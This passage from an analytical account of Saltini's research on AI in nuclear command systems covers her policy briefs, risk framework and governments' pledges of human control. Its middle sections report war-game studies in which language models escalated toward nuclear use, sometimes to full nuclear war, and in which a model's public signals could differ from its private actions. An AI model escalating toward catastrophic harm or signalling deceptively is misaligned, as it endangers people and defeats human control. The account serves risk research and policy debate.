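Su and colleagues cite the 2023 report twice, once among studies of how states might use AI across their nuclear forces and once as a source of proposals for dedicated talks on AI and nuclear weapons, such as bilateral talks between China and the United States. These citations are not entirely independent of Saltini's work, since Su co-wrote the Chinese review for her project and Wan commented on her drafts. Their own proposal combines a general commitment to human control with technical red lines for particular NC3 systems. It resembles Saltini's narrower moratorium, though they cite other authors for the red lines.

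In a July 2026 article, reproduced in nuclear-news' *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026), the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) links to the report to support the statement that no government is advocating AI control of launch decisions. The report supports this, though more firmly for the three Western states than for China and Russia. Unlike Saltini, ICAN concludes that human control cannot make nuclear weapons safe and that states should abolish them.

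The website Russia Matters also published a summary of Saltini's report, but the last seven points it attributes to her do not appear in the report. One is that the sophistication of AI matters less than the basic design of the command system, which is nearly the opposite of her argument that deep learning brings a new and larger set of risks.

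## CNS and later posts, 2024 to 2026

While still working at ELN, Saltini became a non-resident expert on AI at CNS, where she had once been a research assistant. Her undated CNS profile lists her as an ELN policy fellow, a title she had by April 2024, so the CNS post probably began that year. She was also briefing foreign ministries, NATO and the EU's diplomatic service. She had probably left ELN by 30 January 2025, because the biography attached to her essay of that date, *AI and Nuclear Strategy Under Trump 2.0*, mentions only CNS.

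Saltini's next post, as AI-nuclear policy adviser at the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind one of the 2023 studies of AI in NC3, is harder to date. The European Leadership Network (ELN) web page for her February 2025 policy brief mentions the post, but the brief itself does not, so ELN may have updated the page later. ELN's latest biography of her lists the institute among her past employers and collaborators, without dates. It also lists a current research fellowship at the University of Pisa, but doesn't give its dates or subject.

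Saltini moved to the Rhode Island School of Design (RISD), an art and design college, in late 2025 or early 2026. In October 2025 she still appeared under her CNS title in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), a set of answers from the foundation's grantees, but she gave her answer jointly with Tom Weis, an associate professor at RISD. By 10 February 2026 she was RISD's Senior Research Lead, according to *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), an event page of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

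Her work there is probably part of the project the grant funds. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), RISD received $500,000 to study how new technologies affect nuclear decisions and escalation in a crisis. The foundation's grant entry, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Rhode Island School of Design* (2025), does not name Saltini, but it describes immersive simulations of likely nuclear crises, which RISD will run several times with people at different levels of experience. The simulations could test her impression from the 2023 exercises that younger participants trusted AI more. The grant started in September 2025 and lasts 24 months.

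### The brief for the European Union

Saltini wrote the February 2025 brief for a seminar of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European research institutes. The brief is also the nuclear section of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-proliferation and Disarmament*, a compendium by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues. The compendium's other sections cover military AI in general, chemical weapons and biological weapons.

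Saltini repeats the four technical limits she had named in Vienna (unreliability, opacity, vulnerability to cyberattack and misalignment) and adds that hallucinations do not necessarily come from a malfunction. A language model produces answers from statistical relationships between words, and the real world does not follow the smooth probabilities the model has learned.

How dangerous these limits are depends on three variables:

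- the attributes of the model, including its weaknesses
- the role it has, either within NC3 or in a system next to it
- the degree of human control and redundancy, meaning backup systems that still work if the AI fails

In 2023, she had grouped the model's role and its autonomy under integration risk. Treating control as a separate variable that includes redundancy makes the framework more practical, because a state can change the backup even if it cannot fix the model. In her example, a vision model used for early warning is a high risk without checks or backup, but it could be beneficial if engineers have largely dealt with hallucinations and cyber threats and another system does the same job.

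A backup helps much less if it shares the model's data, as participants in the 2023 exercises recognised. If two warning systems each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. If both rely on the same faulty data, these joint false alarms could be almost as frequent as false alarms from one system alone.

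Saltini's central rule is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. She makes the rule stricter in her recommendations, where a failure must not lead to miscalculation or increase the risk of a catastrophe. A false alarm that officers catch within two minutes satisfies the first version but arguably not the second, since any false alarm during a crisis adds some risk. Even the first version needs a maximum acceptable probability, because engineers cannot prove that a catastrophic failure will never happen.

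The rule also has to cover systems outside NC3 that can influence a nuclear decision, such as conventional intelligence platforms. This makes it far harder to apply, because a government would have to examine much of its conventional military, where AI is spreading fastest.

Saltini sees some uses as promising, mainly narrow ones with built-in oversight. She also suggests that hallucinations could help in training and war games by producing unexpected situations. This suggestion is less convincing, because designers can ask a model for unusual scenarios without relying on its errors, and officers could learn the wrong lesson from a false claim about how a weapon works.

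### Thresholds in place of a moratorium

In the brief, Saltini wants researchers to trace how AI in different systems could lead to nuclear escalation, and then to set thresholds for high-risk uses that the P5 could agree on. This is easier for states to accept than the moratorium she called for in 2023, because they would not have to give up AI in NC3 altogether. But the moratorium would have stopped deployment while experts worked out the criteria. The brief includes no interim halt, so states could keep adding AI to their systems for years before anyone agreed on a threshold.

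Besides asking the EU for the research, she wants it to lead international talks on AI and nuclear weapons, perhaps through a task force that would report to the next REAIM summit. She also wants it to bring AI into the NPT, with a working paper aimed at the 2025 Preparatory Committee and the 2026 Review Conference.

Saltini argues for EU leadership partly on the basis of the EU's AI law, which she calls the world's first comprehensive one. That law exempts military uses, so the EU's experience with it is less relevant than she suggests. France is also the only EU member with nuclear weapons. The EU can fund research and convene meetings, but it has no NC3 of its own to restrict.

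### The essay on Trump's second term

Ten days after Donald Trump returned to office, Saltini published her essay on him on the site of Open Nuclear Network, a programme for reducing nuclear risk. She predicted the wish to stay ahead of China would determine almost all of his AI policy. He had repealed President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day and announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure, soon after. His advisers disagreed about regulation. Vice President J.D. Vance saw it as an obstacle to innovation, while Elon Musk warned of existential risks from future AI. Saltini thought focusing only on such risks overlooked the AI systems that armed forces were already adopting.

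Saltini was thinking of conventional forces. In late 2024, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all made deals that brought their AI into defence work. None of these deals was about nuclear weapons, but she expected the effects to reach nuclear decisions because conventional and nuclear systems are entangled.

The essay contains no moratorium either. Saltini assures the new administration that risk assessment is "not about slowing down technological progress", which is quite a change of tone from 2023. She recommends probabilistic risk assessment, an idea she takes from an article she wrote with Yanliang Pan in December 2024. In this method, analysts break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. For a false warning, the steps might be:

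1. The model reports missiles that do not exist.
2. The backup system fails to contradict it.
3. The officer on duty accepts the report.
4. The leader orders a launch.

This could supply the number that her failure rule lacks, but nobody has good estimates for these steps. A model's error rate in tests may not hold in a real crisis, and no one has measured how often officers would believe the model. RISD's simulations could provide rough evidence on the third step, though the volunteers know the threat isn't real.

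### Language models in simulated crises

For misalignment, the brief cites a simulation, published by Rivera and colleagues in January 2024, in which five language models made decisions in war games between invented countries. One model's written justification for moving towards nuclear war was that it just wanted peace in the world. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that most of the models in the simulation escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that some fell into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Saltini notes that the researchers tested the models without modifying them, and that developers could probably train this behaviour away. She doubts that anyone could predict what a model would do in situations unlike its training data.

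In *AI Arms and Influence*, a newer and more detailed study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and it informed only that model.

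| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from small samples. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so full nuclear war happened once for Gemini and twice for GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, as both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents that escalated choices that were already extreme.

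No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. But every game had a winner, which may have made the models less likely to compromise than a real government would be.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is the most relevant to Saltini's argument. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but always did in games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games would have called the model cautious. In their answer to Carnegie Corporation of New York, Saltini and Weis similarly warn that policymakers wrongly treat reasoning models like ordinary software, which can be tested once and then deployed.

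Payne's models had full authority to launch, which no state is proposing to give them. The study by Jensen and colleagues is closer to how a government might use a model, because it asked for recommendations. Eight models answered questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

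The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. This was partly because the researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer and shuffled the options every time. A defence ministry could reduce the randomness to get the same answer more often, but that wouldn't necessarily make the answers better.

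### Whether states would let AI decide

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that such studies address the wrong problem. It begins by wrongly reporting that the models in the King's College study reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. The 95% figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing.

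The argument does not depend on that figure. There is no training data from nuclear wars, and an adversary could manipulate a model's inputs. A US defence law for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop. Above all, politicians do not give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to. Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear decisions, since it is most useful for finding moving targets and nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions, although a government would be unlikely to publish the most sensitive ones.

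The article's arguments about launch authority are persuasive, and Saltini would mostly agree with them. She had found in 2023 that none of the P5 accepts full automation. The disagreement is over what AI does before the decision. The article also argues that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That may be true of a recommendation to strike, but a president has no independent way of knowing whether missiles are in the air. If a model wrongly detects an attack, the president's judgement will be based on false information.

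General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that his command was adding AI to nuclear command and control to speed up human decisions, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. The claim that militaries are not bringing AI into nuclear decisions is therefore also too strong.

The two positions are closer on speed than they look. According to the AI Frontiers article, manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The article treats this as a reason to regulate the weapons instead of worrying about AI in nuclear command. But less time would also give a leader less chance to check a warning, which would increase the danger Saltini describes.

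### The UNIDIR session

On 10 February 2026, Saltini spoke at an online session about what AI means for the NPT. The other panellists were Ian Stewart of CNS and Shota Kamishima of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The session was part of an EU-funded UNIDIR project and the third in a series that UNIDIR organised before that year's Review Conference. It was close to the kind of informal event her brief had recommended.

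UNIDIR's page does not summarise the remarks. Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a webinar that was almost certainly this one. It gives the webinar a different title and misspells Saltini's name, but the speakers match. By this account, she argued that a state that cannot understand how AI influences a rival's decisions may assume the worst and keep its weapons on higher alert, which makes disarmament harder.

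This problem differs from the opacity in her brief, where officers cannot see how their own model reached its conclusion. Better interpretability would help those officers but not a rival, who needs governments to disclose what they use AI for and to make that disclosure believable.

### Official promises of human control

Governments have disclosed little, but more of them now promise human control. Saltini's brief found no such statement from Russia, only a consensus among Russian experts. By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia, that had made the promise in some form. The exceptions were Israel and North Korea.

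The wording of these promises differs in ways that matter.

| Date | States | What people must control or take part in |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, UK, US | all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | endorsers of the REAIM summit document | the same |
| November 2024 | China, US | the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | China, US, by the American account | military decisions that use AI |

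The 2022 wording is the strongest because "informing" a decision plausibly includes early warning and intelligence analysis. The 2024 Biden–Xi statement covers only the final decision, not the software that influences it. Saltini thought such commitments were not enough on their own and hoped that talks between the two countries would go further.

Similar language appeared in a US declaration on military AI in early 2023, but the US removed it that November. Saltini cites unnamed US officials who said that some countries that wanted to join feared any mention of nuclear use would legitimise the weapons. A promise of human control can therefore lose support from states that want to abolish nuclear weapons, as well as from those that want to use AI without restrictions.

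Her essay had urged Trump to keep talking to China, and he did. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he resisted curbs on AI at a White House summit in September 2026, while President Xi called for safeguards. His resistance fits her forecast about American priorities. The two leaders still agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

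Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him more fully, including his statement that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

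This covers far more than the 2024 statement, including the conventional systems that worry Saltini. But being "involved" is weaker than being in control, since an officer who approves a machine's targets without checking them is still involved. Bessent also spoke of "SI", or superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. It is therefore unclear whether the agreement covers a system as modest as a vision model that searches satellite images for signs of a launch.
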